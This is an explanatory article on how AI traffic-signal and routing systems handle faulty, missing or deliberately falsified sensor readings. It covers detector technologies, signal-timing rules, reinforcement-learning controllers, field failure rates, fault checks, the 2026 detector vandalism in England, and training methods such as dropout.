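# Safety and reliability of AI traffic management when sensor data is noisy, missing or falsified

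## How traffic is measured and how signals and routes are chosen

Traffic management divides road space and time among people who want to use the same piece of road at the same moment. Cities do this mainly with signals, which give each movement through a junction its turn, and route guidance, which steers drivers towards one road rather than another. Both increasingly use machine-learning software. It acts on data from road sensors, vehicles and phones, and that data can be inaccurate, missing or deliberately false.

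### Where the readings come from

A detector is any device that reports traffic at a place, and a reading is a value that a detector or a vehicle reports, such as a queue length or a speed. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006), the first detector to control a traffic signal was a microphone that Charles Adler, a railway signal engineer, put on a utility pole at a Baltimore intersection in 1928. Drivers triggered it by sounding their horns.

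By the time of the handbook, the most common detector by far was the wire loop, a coil in a slot cut into the pavement. The metal of a passing vehicle changes the coil's inductance. Loops count vehicles more accurately than the other common techniques, and rain, fog and snow do not affect them. But a single loop directly measures only whether a vehicle is there or has passed, so software has to infer speed, usually by assuming a vehicle length. If the loop is 2 metres long and the software assumes 5-metre cars, it calculates that a vehicle covering the loop for half a second travelled 7 metres in that time, at 50 km/h. A 12-metre lorry at the same speed covers the loop for a full second, so the software reports 25 km/h, half the true speed, even though nothing is broken.

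Cameras with image-processing software cover several lanes at once and can often measure speed and identify vehicle type as well as count vehicles. They need a clear view. A tall vehicle can hide the lane behind it, which causes an undercount, or overlap the next lane in the image, which causes an overcount. Radar measures speed directly and works in bad weather at the short ranges involved, but continuous-wave Doppler radar cannot detect stopped vehicles, such as those waiting at a red light.

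The remaining sources move with the traffic. A connected vehicle broadcasts its position and speed to roadside equipment, so its readings cover a whole approach, while a loop covers one spot. Vehicles without the equipment don't appear in this data, so the software must estimate them. Phones provide similar data on a much larger scale. In 2006 the handbook listed phone location as an emerging source and left it out of scope. *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026) reports that Google Maps now predicts traffic from its users' real-time information and historical data from governments.

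### Phases, greens and clearance

A phase is a set of compatible movements that get a green light together, such as traffic going straight in both directions on a main road. The Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, sets out the time limits for each phase.

The minimum green is the shortest green a movement can get. It is typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. If the minimum is too short, drivers who expected to get through brake instead, which raises the risk of rear-end crashes. Where people cross without a push button, the minimum also has to be long enough for them to cross. Crossing a 60-foot road at 3.5 feet per second takes 17 seconds, plus the time to notice the walk signal and step off the kerb.

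The maximum green limits how long a phase can stay green while someone else is waiting. On a fast main road, the limit is typically 50 to 70 seconds. The limit is meant partly to guard against broken detectors.

Between two conflicting phases comes the clearance interval, the yellow and all-red time in which road users leave the junction. On a level road the manual's formula for it reduces to

clearance interval = t + v / (2a) + (W + L) / v

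where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, W the width of the junction and L the length of a vehicle. The first two terms give the yellow, long enough for a driver either to stop or to reach the junction. The last gives the all-red, long enough to drive across. With the usual values of 1 second for t, 10 feet per second squared for a and 20 feet for L, an approach at 30 mph to a 70-foot junction needs 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of all-red.

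An engineer sets every quantity on the right-hand side in advance, and each describes the site or an assumed driver rather than a live sensor reading. A false queue length therefore cannot shorten the yellow, as long as the software that chooses the phases cannot change the clearance interval. Much of the safety case for learned control depends on this restriction.

### From timetables to learned controllers

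Signal control comes in four broad grades, and each grade up depends more heavily on its readings.

Fixed-time control follows a preset timetable and uses no detectors. The manual describes this as an advantage because detector failures cannot affect this type of control. However, the timetable does not adjust to current traffic.

Actuated control uses simple rules to start or extend a green light when a detector registers traffic. An arriving vehicle places a "call" for its phase. Each further vehicle extends the green until the gap between vehicles exceeds a preset length or the green reaches its maximum. The effect of a fault is easy to predict. A failed detector normally places a continuous call, as if vehicles never stopped coming, so its phase runs to the maximum in every cycle. Other drivers wait longer than they should, but only up to a limit an engineer set in advance.

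Adaptive control adjusts the timings of many junctions together as traffic changes. The two best-known systems are SCATS and SCOOT. The New South Wales government developed SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, in 1975, and it is used at more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are*. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* explains that SCATS uses detector counts and traffic density to set how each cycle's green time is divided among the phases, how long the cycle lasts, and how far the start of green at one junction lags behind its neighbour's. The British system SCOOT changes the same three quantities "in frequent, small increments", according to the original report, *SCOOT* (1981). Its computer predicts the delays and stops that a small change would cause and keeps the changes that help. The small steps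 limit how far a brief run of bad readings can move the timings.

A learned controller is signal control software whose decision rule comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, see an advantage in most modern reinforcement learning because it does not need a model that predicts traffic, whereas current adaptive systems do. But a learned controller's response to faulty data is harder to predict. An engineer can read an actuated controller's rules and work out how it will respond to a stuck detector, but usually has to test a trained neural network on the faulty reading to find out.

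### Reinforcement learning at one junction

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, use a simple junction with four approaches, four lanes on each approach, and four signal phases.

The state is the true traffic situation, and the observation is what the controller receives about it. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) write the relation as o = O(s), where s is the state, o is the observation and O stands for everything between the street and the software. Papers often call the observation "the state", which is harmless when detectors work perfectly. Rodrigues and Azevedo build the observation by measuring the queue in each lane and keeping the longest queue among the lanes that each phase serves, so four phases give an observation of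 four numbers.

The action, in one of the two versions they tried, is the choice of the next phase. The controller chooses every 10 seconds, and a change of phase brings 3 seconds of yellow. (In the other version the phases keep their order and the controller lengthens or shortens their greens in steps of 5 seconds.)

The reward measures how far the queues have shrunk since the last decision. Square the longest queue for each phase, add the squares, and subtract the new total from the old one. Say the queues are 9, 4, 3 and 2 vehicles, which gives 81 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 110. The first phase gets green, and 10 seconds later the queues are 5, 5, 3 and 3, which gives 68. The reward is 42. Squaring makes long queues count for more: cutting a queue from 9 to 8 earns 17 points, and cutting one from 3 to 2 earns 5. (The formula as printed has the two totals the other way round, which would pay the controller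 for letting queues grow. It is presumably a slip of sign.)

A controller that chased only the next reward would do badly, because a green that clears one street now may fill another a minute later. So the training estimates an action value, the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], given state s and action a now

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the present action, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Kwesiga and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Rodrigues and Azevedo train a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs one Q for each phase, and the controller picks the phase with the highest Q. During training it sometimes picks at random, to learn about other choices. After each decision, the algorithm compares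 the old estimate with the reward received plus γ times the highest Q in the new situation, and adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to that sum. Training ran for up to 80 simulated sessions of four hours each.

If the detectors on the busiest approach fail and report zero, the network still computes its four values, but as if the queue of nine did not exist, and it will probably give green to another approach. The real queue then grows each cycle while the reading stays at zero. If the controller is still learning on the street, the failure does more damage, because the reward is calculated from the same queue readings and so includes no penalty for ignoring that approach.

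The design of Kwesiga and colleagues is closer to the equipment in real signal cabinets. The controller observes how long the current green has lasted and the number of vehicles in each lane, which they assume connected vehicles or cameras can supply. The reward is the negative of total delay. The controller chooses among eight permitted combinations of movements. Before the network's preference takes effect, a filter removes any choice that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance interval. In simulation, the controller reduced average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. A version trained on one pattern of trips did worse when the pattern changed substantially, even though every reading was accurate, so bad data is only one way a learned controller can meet a situation outside its training. Training on varied patterns prevented most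 of this decline.

### From speeds to routes

A navigation service divides the road network into links and calculates a travel time for each by dividing its length by the speed of its traffic. It then searches for the route with the shortest total travel time. The service gets the speeds mostly from phones already on the road, supplements them with past patterns for that hour and day, and uses a forecast to adjust them for links the driver will reach later.

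A 2-kilometre link that normally flows at 50 km/h takes 2.4 minutes to drive. If the phones on it start to report 15 km/h, the estimated travel time rises to 8 minutes, and a 3-kilometre detour at 40 km/h becomes the better choice because it takes 4.5 minutes. The service gives the same advice whether the low speeds come from a crash, a queue for a car park or incorrect speed data.

The effect of the advice on traffic depends on which drivers hear it and which follow it. Nguyen and colleagues simulate this in two steps. Drivers must first learn of an incident from the radio, roadside signs, an app or seeing it themselves. A logit model, a standard formula that converts the attractiveness of an option into a probability, then gives each driver's chance of leaving the planned route, based on the gain they expect and the loss they hope to avoid. Most earlier studies of learned signal control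 during incidents left out rerouting, so the simulated queue stayed at the site of the incident. On real roads, some of that traffic moves to other junctions, whose signal controllers must then handle it.

### Bad data, lost time and lost safety

Sensor readings can be unreliable in three ways. A noisy reading arrives but is inaccurate, as when a detector records a lorry at half its speed or a camera misses a car behind a bus. A missing reading never arrives, because a detector has failed or a link has dropped a message. A falsified reading is one that someone has deliberately made untrue.

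Noisy, missing and falsified data can be hard to tell apart in practice. A missing reading often reaches the software as a zero, which is also the correct reading for an empty lane, or as a failed detector's constant signal that a vehicle is present, which looks like heavy traffic. The difference between noise and falsification matters more when choosing a remedy. Averaging helps with random errors on separate detectors because they tend to cancel out, but someone who falsifies reports can make all the errors point the same way and time them to do the most harm.

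Each kind can reduce efficiency or safety, and the research literature tends to treat the two together. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define robustness as stable and efficient performance under adverse conditions "while ensuring safety, efficiency, and stability". A loss of efficiency means longer queues, more stops and a higher average travel time, which is the mean time vehicles take to cross the simulated network and the usual score in this research. A loss of safety means a higher chance that somebody gets hurt. If a wrong reading gives an empty street a green light, drivers on the other street lose half a minute. The same reading could give two conflicting streams a green light at once only if neither the controller's fixed rules nor the conflict monitor stopped it. The conflict monitor is separate hardware in the signal cabinet that forces the signals into a safe mode.

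Most bad readings are therefore a nuisance rather than a danger, but there are exceptions. On fast roads, engineers place detectors well upstream so that the controller can end a green when no vehicle is at the distance where a driver hesitates between braking and carrying on. A detector stuck on a continuous call removes that protection, because the green then runs to its maximum and ends even if a vehicle is at that distance. Some cities also now use detectors directly for safety. *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026) describes signals in Albuquerque and Portland that stay red by default and turn green earlier for drivers whom a speed sensor registers at or below the limit. At the first Portland intersection to try this, average speed fell from 39 mph to the 30 mph limit. If that sensor read low, speeding drivers would also get the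 early green, and the fault would not appear in delay figures.

### What runs on real streets

AI has reached a fair number of signals, in several different roles.

The lightest use of AI in signal timing is advisory. Google's Green Light models traffic from Maps driving trends and recommends changes to existing timing plans, which city engineers can then implement. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) lists 114 intersections in Boston and 18 cities in total. Green Light works from historical data and, as Android Authority points out, does not adjust lights in real time. A faulty reading would change a signal only if it distorted the historical pattern and an engineer then accepted the resulting recommendation.

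Chinese cities have gone further. 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a Beijing Daily report from June, describes a system at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district that generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. Speeds at 13 of those junctions rose by about 21%. In Chaoyang district, a second system had taken over signals at 62 junctions by late August, and 北京日报's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that average delay at the main ones fell by at least 15%. The largest of these three deployments is in Shanghai, where 人民網日本語版's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026), a story on the Japanese site of the People's Daily, reports that more than 1,200 junctions have an AI congestion system and that speeds at them rose by an average of 4.1%.

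None of these three reports mentions reinforcement learning, so they are evidence of AI-based control but not necessarily of learned controllers in the strict sense. The Chaoyang system uses roadside video and internet navigation data, so phone data that once affected only route advice now also helps set the lights there.

Information from other places is less complete. The Israeli company NoTraffic controls signals using its own cameras and radar, and says it has cut congestion by 30% to 50% in many cases. i24NEWS's *Can AI put an end to traffic jams?* (2026) repeats that figure without an outside check. Mirjalili's *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (July 2026) reports that Australia's first trial of an AI traffic light was planned for later that year, at a single intersection north of Brisbane.

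These gains depend on the signal timing they are measured against. According to *Dynamic traffic control system split cycle and offset optimisation technique SCOOT*, SCOOT cut delay by 12% against up-to-date fixed-time plans and by 20% against plans about three years old, so a good part of the larger gain came from the age of the old plans. A researcher named Liu, whose retiming tool reduced stops by as much as 30% in Birmingham, Michigan, gave a similar explanation in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, saying the town had fixed-time lights and old traffic counts. The Haidian report also compares its system with lights that keep one timetable around the clock, which is about the easiest baseline to improve on.

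Reinforcement learning in particular is still used mostly in simulators. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it "remains largely undeployed in real-world urban networks", and that most studies assume stable traffic and leave out incidents and sensor errors. The newest papers also rely mostly on simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports delay 46.3% below fixed-time control and 34.4% below actuated control at one simulated junction with real demand profiles. Kwesiga and colleagues tested on a hypothetical junction with no right turns, where the simulated drivers kept the software's default behaviour. They list several problems to solve before field use, including how a controller performs on traffic it did not train on. For systems already on the street, the published figures cover speed, stops and delay, and the press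 accounts do not report what happens at those junctions when a camera fails.

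## How detectors fail and how faults are noticed

When a detector fails, the signal controller usually still receives data, which may be a zero, a value that never changes, or a believable but wrong number. Sometimes it receives nothing, which is the easiest case to handle because software can detect that a message is overdue and switch to a timetable, unless it is programmed to store the gap as a zero. A believable wrong number is the hardest to handle, because nothing about it prompts a check.

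A detector reading that is too high mostly wastes green time, but one that is too low may leave a driver waiting at a red light that does not change, and the driver may eventually go through it.

### Loops that stick or miscount

A loop that sticks on places a continuous call for green, which delays other drivers but leaves nobody stranded. A loop that sticks off makes its lane appear empty, and an actuated controller skips a phase that no vehicle has called. A driver waiting over a dead loop in a side street may then get no green until someone pulls up in a lane where the detector works. For this reason, a failed loop normally places a continuous call, but the equipment can do this only for failures it can detect, such as a broken wire. If the loop's electronics are off or badly tuned, the controller receives only zeros, which it treats as an empty lane.

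Loops can also miscount. A loop sometimes registers a vehicle in the next lane (splashover) or counts one long vehicle as two (pulse breakup). Pulse breakup hardly affects an actuated signal, which responds only to whether a vehicle is present, and splashover occasionally triggers an unnecessary green. A learned controller that compares queue lengths will include the extra vehicles in its comparison.

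According to Minnesota Transportation Research's *Using Alternative Technologies to Detect Vehicles at Signalized Intersections* (2024), loops don't always detect electric cars, motorcycles or bicycles. A cyclist alone at a red light can produce the same reading as an empty road, and a check for broken loops won't find the problem because the loop is working properly.

### How many loops work

The longest record of loop failures covered here comes from California's freeways. Caltrans, the state transport department, sends its loop data to an archive called the Performance Measurement System (PeMS). *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007) described the input as 2 gigabytes a day "of wildly varying quality". *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) found that only about 60% of the network gave reliable readings on a typical day in 2005.

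Researchers followed the loop detectors in three districts for 27 months. About a quarter of the loops in the San Francisco Bay Area never worked in that time. Across the three districts, though, most loops repeatedly failed and recovered without any obvious cause.

In 2005 and 2006, crews made 9,310 visits to suspect loop detectors in Caltrans's Bay Area and Los Angeles districts, and recorded many of the loops as fixed. Rajagopal and Varaiya compared data from before and after the visits and found that the loops recorded as fixed had improved slightly, but those the crews had not fixed had improved by almost as much. Caltrans had chosen which loops to visit from their status on a single day, so the list presumably included many that were about to recover anyway. Among loops that had never worked, the real success rate was below 5%.

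Some of the failures were in the communication network rather than the loops. Up to 20 roadside cabinets could share one telephone line, and in two of the three districts the system did not resend lost messages. No Bay Area loop had a clean record for the whole of 2006, but 40% did if days with too few messages are counted as network faults instead of loop faults. These outages would not have affected a controller in the same cabinet as the loop, but software in a control centre, where systems that coordinate many junctions often run, would have lost its readings.

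Recent figures are mostly worse. The table compares the 2005 shares with those for the second quarter of 2025, which come from three 2025 Caltrans reports: the *District 07 Mobility Performance Report* for Los Angeles and Ventura, the *District 04 Mobility Performance Report* for the Bay Area, and the *District 11 Mobility Performance Report* for San Diego.

| District | Loops working, late 2005 | Loops working, mid-2025 |
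|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and Ventura | 65% | 23.2% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 60% | 52.7% |
| San Diego | 95% | 57% |

The share of Bay Area loops that work has fallen since 2005, but the network has grown from about 5,100 loops to about 11,600, so the number of working loops has roughly doubled. San Diego's 2005 figure comes from before PeMS included most of its ramp loops, which tend to do worse. The Los Angeles figures are hard to explain away, and Caltrans gives no reason for them.

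The share of working loops in the Bay Area is more than twice that in Los Angeles, so loop technology alone can't be the cause of the failures. Rajagopal and Varaiya already suspected in 2007 that the differences between districts resulted from a history of maintenance or neglect. Statewide, Caltrans' *2026 Performance Benchmark Report Preview* (2026) rates 80% of traffic management systems as good, against a target of 90% by 2027, but that category includes much more than loops.

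These are all freeway loops, so their failure rates may not apply to city junctions, where the equipment and maintenance crews are different.

### Cameras in snow, glare and darkness

Many cities are replacing loops with cameras, partly because cameras are cheaper to install. *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota* (Grossman, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) prices loops for one T-shaped junction at about $49,800, and two camera-based systems at about $34,300 and $29,800. It also states that no other method has yet matched a well-placed loop.

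In interviews, signal operators blamed weather for most camera failures. Snow, rain or dirt collects on the lens and stays there until somebody cleans it. Hennepin County, which runs 450 signals on video and has no loop detectors left, spends between $188,000 and $218,000 a year on lens cleaning and calls heated lenses "absolutely necessary". Low sun washes out the picture's contrast. In the field data, glare had a smaller effect than blocked lenses and mostly made detections early or late.

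The signal a blinded camera sends to the controller depends on the design. If the software detects that the image is unusable, it can place a continuous call, as a failed loop does. Otherwise, it reports an empty road. In the winter of 2021, detection failures forced Minnesota to put several junctions on recall, a setting in which the controller behaves as if someone were always waiting on every phase. Grossman and colleagues describe such failures as safety hazards until someone discovers them.

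*Evaluation of Vehicle Detection Systems for Traffic Signal Operations* (Zender, Chang and Abdel-Rahim, 2016) reports error rates by light and weather from a field test in Idaho. The test covered nine commercial systems at the stop line of one junction: four cameras, two radars, a thermal imager and two camera-radar hybrids. In the lane for through traffic and right turns, six of the nine missed fewer than 1% of vehicles by day, but only two did at night. The worst rate was 3.4%, for a radar at night. Weather had little effect on misses, which stayed below 3% for every system in wind, rain and snow.

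False calls were more common and varied much more with conditions. Nearly every system made more of them at night. In the left-turn lane, the rates at night ranged from 0.5% for one radar to 19.2% for the thermal imager. Some false calls there happened when drivers turning out of the side street cut across the empty lane. Wind, rain and snow raised the false-call rate in that lane in every comparison, in one case by more than 30%.

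False calls are better than misses at a signal, because a false call usually wastes a few seconds of green, while a miss can make the signal skip a driver's whole phase. But a low miss rate is less reassuring at night. When a camera misses one vehicle in a queue, the vehicle behind it places the call and both get through. A driver alone on the approach has no vehicle behind to place the call, and drivers are most likely to be alone at night, when most of the systems missed more vehicles.

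The Idaho equipment is now more than ten years old. Camera systems increasingly use neural networks to find vehicles, but the trade-off between misses and false calls remains. The network gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and the software discards any that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false calls, and the right setting changes with the weather.

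*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how weather affects detection by cameras mounted on vehicles. A single threshold for all weather missed too much in fog. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each condition to keep misses within 20%, false alarms ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image. A roadside camera should do much better because it watches the same scene all day, but its misses are also hard to notice. In the paper's words, a miss "leaves no trace at run time". The network can overlook more vehicles while its confidence scores look the same.

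### What radar misses

Darkness and glare don't affect radar, and it had the fewest false calls in Idaho. *Field Evaluation of Smart Sensor Vehicle Detectors at Intersections*, an older test of two radar products in normal weather, found that at least 94% of one product's stop-line detections and 96% of the other's were correct. Those percentages cover only the detections made, so they don't measure how many vehicles the radars missed.

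How often a detector misses a vehicle depends heavily on where the vehicle is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) compared a roadside radar's detections with the true position of each vehicle, frame by frame. The radar detected only 55% of the vehicles close to it, mainly because of the angle at which it pointed. It also did worse with vehicles that were far away, in the outer lanes or behind large vehicles. A vehicle missed in one frame could still be detected in the next, so the share of nearby vehicles missed altogether may be lower than 45%.

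Performance also fell in congestion, when vehicles stood close together or hid one another. The count is therefore most likely to be too low when the queue is long, but it may still be believable, such as nine vehicles instead of twelve. This error would barely affect an actuated signal, but a learned controller comparing that approach with another might give the green to the wrong one.

### Too few connected vehicles

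Data from connected vehicles can be misleading even when every message is accurate, because most vehicles send none. If one vehicle in ten is connected, at random, and nine vehicles are waiting, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of them is connected. The roadside equipment would then receive no messages, just as it would if the road were empty.

Software can try to correct for this by dividing the number of connected vehicles by their share of traffic. One connected vehicle then stands for ten. On average this gives the right answer, but the typical error (the standard deviation) for a queue of n vehicles and a connected share p is

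√( n(1 − p) / p )

The length of a queue can be estimated by dividing the number of connected vehicles in it by the share of all vehicles that are connected. For a queue of nine vehicles and a share of 10%, the standard error of this estimate is nine vehicles, as large as the queue itself. If half of all vehicles were connected, the standard error would fall to three vehicles, and the chance of receiving no data from the queue would be 0.2%.

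Averaging over more cycles reduces this error but doesn't correct a wrong value of p. If the software assumes p is 10% on a road where it is really 5%, it will on average estimate every queue at half its true length. The share may well differ between neighbourhoods and times of day, so streets with older cars could systematically get less green time.

### The standard checks

PeMS is a good example of how agencies look for faults. It expects a reading from each loop every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. Every midnight it tests the day's readings, as Rajagopal and Varaiya set out:

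1. **Did enough readings arrive?** If a loop sent none, PeMS looks at the loops that share its equipment. When every loop on a communication line is silent, the line is probably down. When every loop in one cabinet is silent, the cabinet may have lost its power or its link. A single silent loop suggests bad wiring or a configuration error.
2. **Are too many of them zero?** Then the electronics behind the loop are probably off.
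3. **Are too many of them very high?** The limit on the main road is 70% occupancy, which is the share of the time that a vehicle covers the loop. On ramps it is 20 vehicles in 30 seconds. A loop that often exceeds the limit is probably stuck on.
4. **Do the count and the occupancy contradict each other?** If the loop is often covered but has counted no vehicles, it may be hanging on after a vehicle has left.
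5. **Does the same non-zero occupancy keep repeating?** Real traffic varies, so the loop has probably frozen.

A loop that passes all of these counts as good for that day.

The tests look for too many odd readings because one odd reading proves little. Occupancy can exceed 70% in an ordinary traffic jam, and a zero is normal at four in the morning. Chen et al. moved from judging single readings to judging a long series of them, which made the diagnosis more reliable. (Their method also estimates the missing values from neighbouring loops.)

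A check that reports faults at midnight is soon enough for planners, but by then a signal controller that makes a decision every ten seconds has used the bad readings all day. Faster checks have to allow for how much traffic is expected. If vehicles arrive at random at an average of two a minute, the chance of ten minutes without one is about one in 500 million, so ten minutes of zeros almost certainly means a fault. At an average of one vehicle every ten minutes, the chance is 37%, so the same zeros are little evidence of a fault.

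### Faults that pass the checks

These tests catch loops whose data no longer looks like that of a working loop, but they don't check whether the measurements are accurate. Rajagopal and Varaiya acknowledge this and add that the network would look significantly worse if PeMS did check accuracy. The 60% figure for 2005 therefore probably makes the network look better than it was.

A loop detector that misses every second vehicle produces readings that look like those from a quieter road. In 30 seconds of free-flowing freeway traffic, ten cars might pass at 100 km/h, each covering the loop for a quarter of a second, which gives an occupancy of about 8%. The faulty loop records five cars and 4%. Neither number is near a limit, both rise and fall with the traffic, and they are consistent with each other. Software even calculates the correct speed from them, because the calculation depends on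 their ratio, which the fault doesn't change.

Comparing a detector's counts with those of a neighbouring detector can expose this fault. If no vehicles can leave or join between the two, their daily totals should nearly match. This is harder in a city, where vehicles turn off, park and come out of driveways. Comparing a detector with its own counts from past days needs no neighbour, and would reveal a count that suddenly halved. It would not reveal a loop that has undercounted since installation, because the past counts contain the same error. It can also raise a false alarm when traffic changes, for example on a public holiday or during roadworks.

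Grossman and colleagues combined the two comparisons at six Minnesota junctions in the winter of 2022–23. They compared the number of cars each camera system detected, and how long the cars stayed in its detection zones, with past averages, and did the same for the older detectors at the junction. If both sets of figures looked abnormal, the traffic itself had probably changed, perhaps because of a snowstorm. If only the camera system's figures did, they counted a malfunction and checked the video for anything blocking the lens. Of the two products they tested, the one with fewer malfunctions overall had its lenses blocked more.

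The method treats the older detectors as correct, although the researchers could not always establish what kind they were, so it misses faults that affect the older detectors and the sensors being checked at the same time. It also measures agreement with the past by Pearson correlation, which shows whether two series rise and fall together but ignores their level. If a camera suddenly began to miss exactly half the cars in every interval, its counts would correlate with its own history as strongly as if it had counted every car. A separate test of the totals would catch this fault.

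Staff in St Paul, which has 390 signals, review its detection every three weeks and after strong winds. Central software alerts them to some failures between reviews, but a fault that sets off no alert could last for weeks.

### The destruction of detectors in England in 2026

Vandals disabled many detectors in England in spring 2026. Cambridgeshire County Council's *Traffic lights vandalised across the county* (2026) reports about 200 damaged units at around 50 sites, most of them in Cambridge, in the two weeks after the early May bank holiday weekend. Vandals hit nine sites within 50 minutes on the Monday. The council's *Traffic signals* lists 191 junctions and 228 crossings with signals in the county, so the damage affected roughly one in eight of these sites.

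A typical incident cost about £250 to repair, and a replacement unit cost between £250 and £1,500. The council said signals with damaged detectors go back to fixed-time control, which causes congestion and delay "as well as potential safety issues". One of the sites was a crossing outside Park Primary School in Histon, where sensors help large groups of children cross safely. The council did not mention any injuries in its statement.

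Later that month the damage spread to Sleaford in Lincolnshire, where two sets of traffic lights lost equipment including ten sensors. Lincolnshire County Council's *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford* put the repairs at around £8,000. A group calling itself the Blade Runners claimed responsibility and described the sensors as weapons. Anthony Gent, the council's principal engineer for traffic signals, replied that adaptive cruise control uses the same technology. He was more worried about the junction, which now worked so inefficiently that people "may be tempted to run a red signal".

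By September, traffic cameras had been vandalised in Warwickshire too. In *Traffic camera vandalism*, Warwickshire County Council blamed false claims on social media that the units emit radiation that causes dementia, Covid and brain tumours. It warned that signals might have to revert to fixed-time control, which would be less responsive to pedestrians and cyclists, and that repairs would mean more roadworks. Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026), a third-hand account of reporting by the Guardian, says that police arrested a woman who had climbed a ladder with bolt cutters and the man holding the ladder.

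A wrecked detector is one of the easier data faults to handle, because it stops reporting and the signal can go back to a timetable. Simultaneous failures are harder to plan for. Comparing a detector with its neighbours, or filling its gaps with their data, works when one detector fails on its own, but much less well when someone has damaged every detector at that junction and the next.

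## Training signal controllers to tolerate faulty readings

Fault checks miss some bad readings and catch others too late, so a signal controller will sometimes act on false data. One remedy is to train the controller so that bad readings do less harm. Most attempts put faults into the simulator during training, change the neural network so that it depends less on any one reading, or both.

### Why unfamiliar readings cause trouble

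Training adjusts the network until its estimates are roughly right for the situations that come up in the simulator. It does not check the estimates for other situations, but the controller still acts on them.

A dead detector can easily create such a situation. Suppose the network receives each phase's queue length and the time since its last green. With perfect detectors, a busy approach that has been red for two minutes always has a queue. If its detector fails and reports zero, the network receives two values that were each common in training but never occurred together. Its estimate may be sensible by chance, or it may be far off.

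A simulator with perfect sensor readings also encourages a controller to depend on fragile information. Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, note that reinforcement learning tends to exploit the flaws of its simulator. If the simulated count in one lane is always right, a controller can base its whole decision on that count without performing worse in training, but it may perform much worse on the street when the count is wrong.

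### An experiment with failing detectors

Rodrigues and Azevedo ran the experiment that later work on this problem usually starts from. It uses their simulated junction with four phases and a decision every 10 seconds. Each detector switches at random between working and failing, and a failed detector reports a queue of zero. At each step, a working detector has a 1% chance of failing and a failed one has a 5% chance of recovering. The share of readings lost in the long run is therefore

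0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

and the average failure lasts 1 / 0.05 = 20 steps, or a little over three minutes if a step is one decision. Real detectors also tend to fail for a stretch of time. This is harder to handle than isolated errors, because the next reading doesn't correct the last one.

If the detectors on the junction's 16 lanes each fail independently with a probability of one sixth, the controller receives a fully correct set of readings only about 5% of the time during training.

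The controller's simplest protection is to pass only the longest queue in each phase to the network. Suppose a phase serves two lanes with 12 and 9 cars waiting, and a rival phase has 7. If the detector in the longer lane fails, the phase's value drops from 12 to 9, which is still more than 7, so a controller that favours the longest queue makes the same choice. If every detector for the phase fails, the value drops to 0 and the rival phase gets the green light. At the failure rate above, two independent detectors are both out only one thirty-sixth of the time.

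Taking the longest queue protects only against readings that are too low. A detector stuck at 20 cars would set the value for its phase even if the other lanes had short queues. Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated only failures in which the detector reads zero, but a failed loop normally places a continuous call. If the software recorded that call as a long queue, taking the maximum would do more harm than taking an average.

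The network also receives the time since each phase last had a green. This comes from the controller's own clock, so a detector failure can't corrupt it. If a phase has been red for three minutes and its detectors register no queue, the network can learn to give it a green anyway. The published results don't include a version without this input, so they don't show how much it helps.

Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step, so the remaining units have to produce a good estimate without them. The network learns not to depend on any single unit and develops several overlapping ways to reach an estimate, which draw on different combinations of inputs. After training, all the units are on, and the estimate is roughly an average over these ways. A failed detector makes some of them unreliable but leaves others usable.

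The table shows average travel times in seconds. Both controllers had trained with the kind of failure on which the researchers then scored them.

| Failure | Readings lost | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts | Single lanes | 222 | 315 |
| Short bursts | Whole phases | 286 | 355 |
| Bursts ten times longer, same share lost | Single lanes | 233 | 259 |
| Bursts ten times longer, same share lost | Whole phases | 281 | 437 |
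| One failure lasting two hours | One lane | 215 | 223 |
| One failure lasting two hours | One phase | 234 | 241 |

With no failures, the learned controller took 202 seconds. Actuated control took 300 and fixed-time control 341, both without failures.

Dropout helped in every case, and it helped most when whole phases lost their readings for a long time. In both tests where whole phases lost readings in bursts, the learned controller trained without dropout did worse than a fixed timetable, which uses no detector readings.

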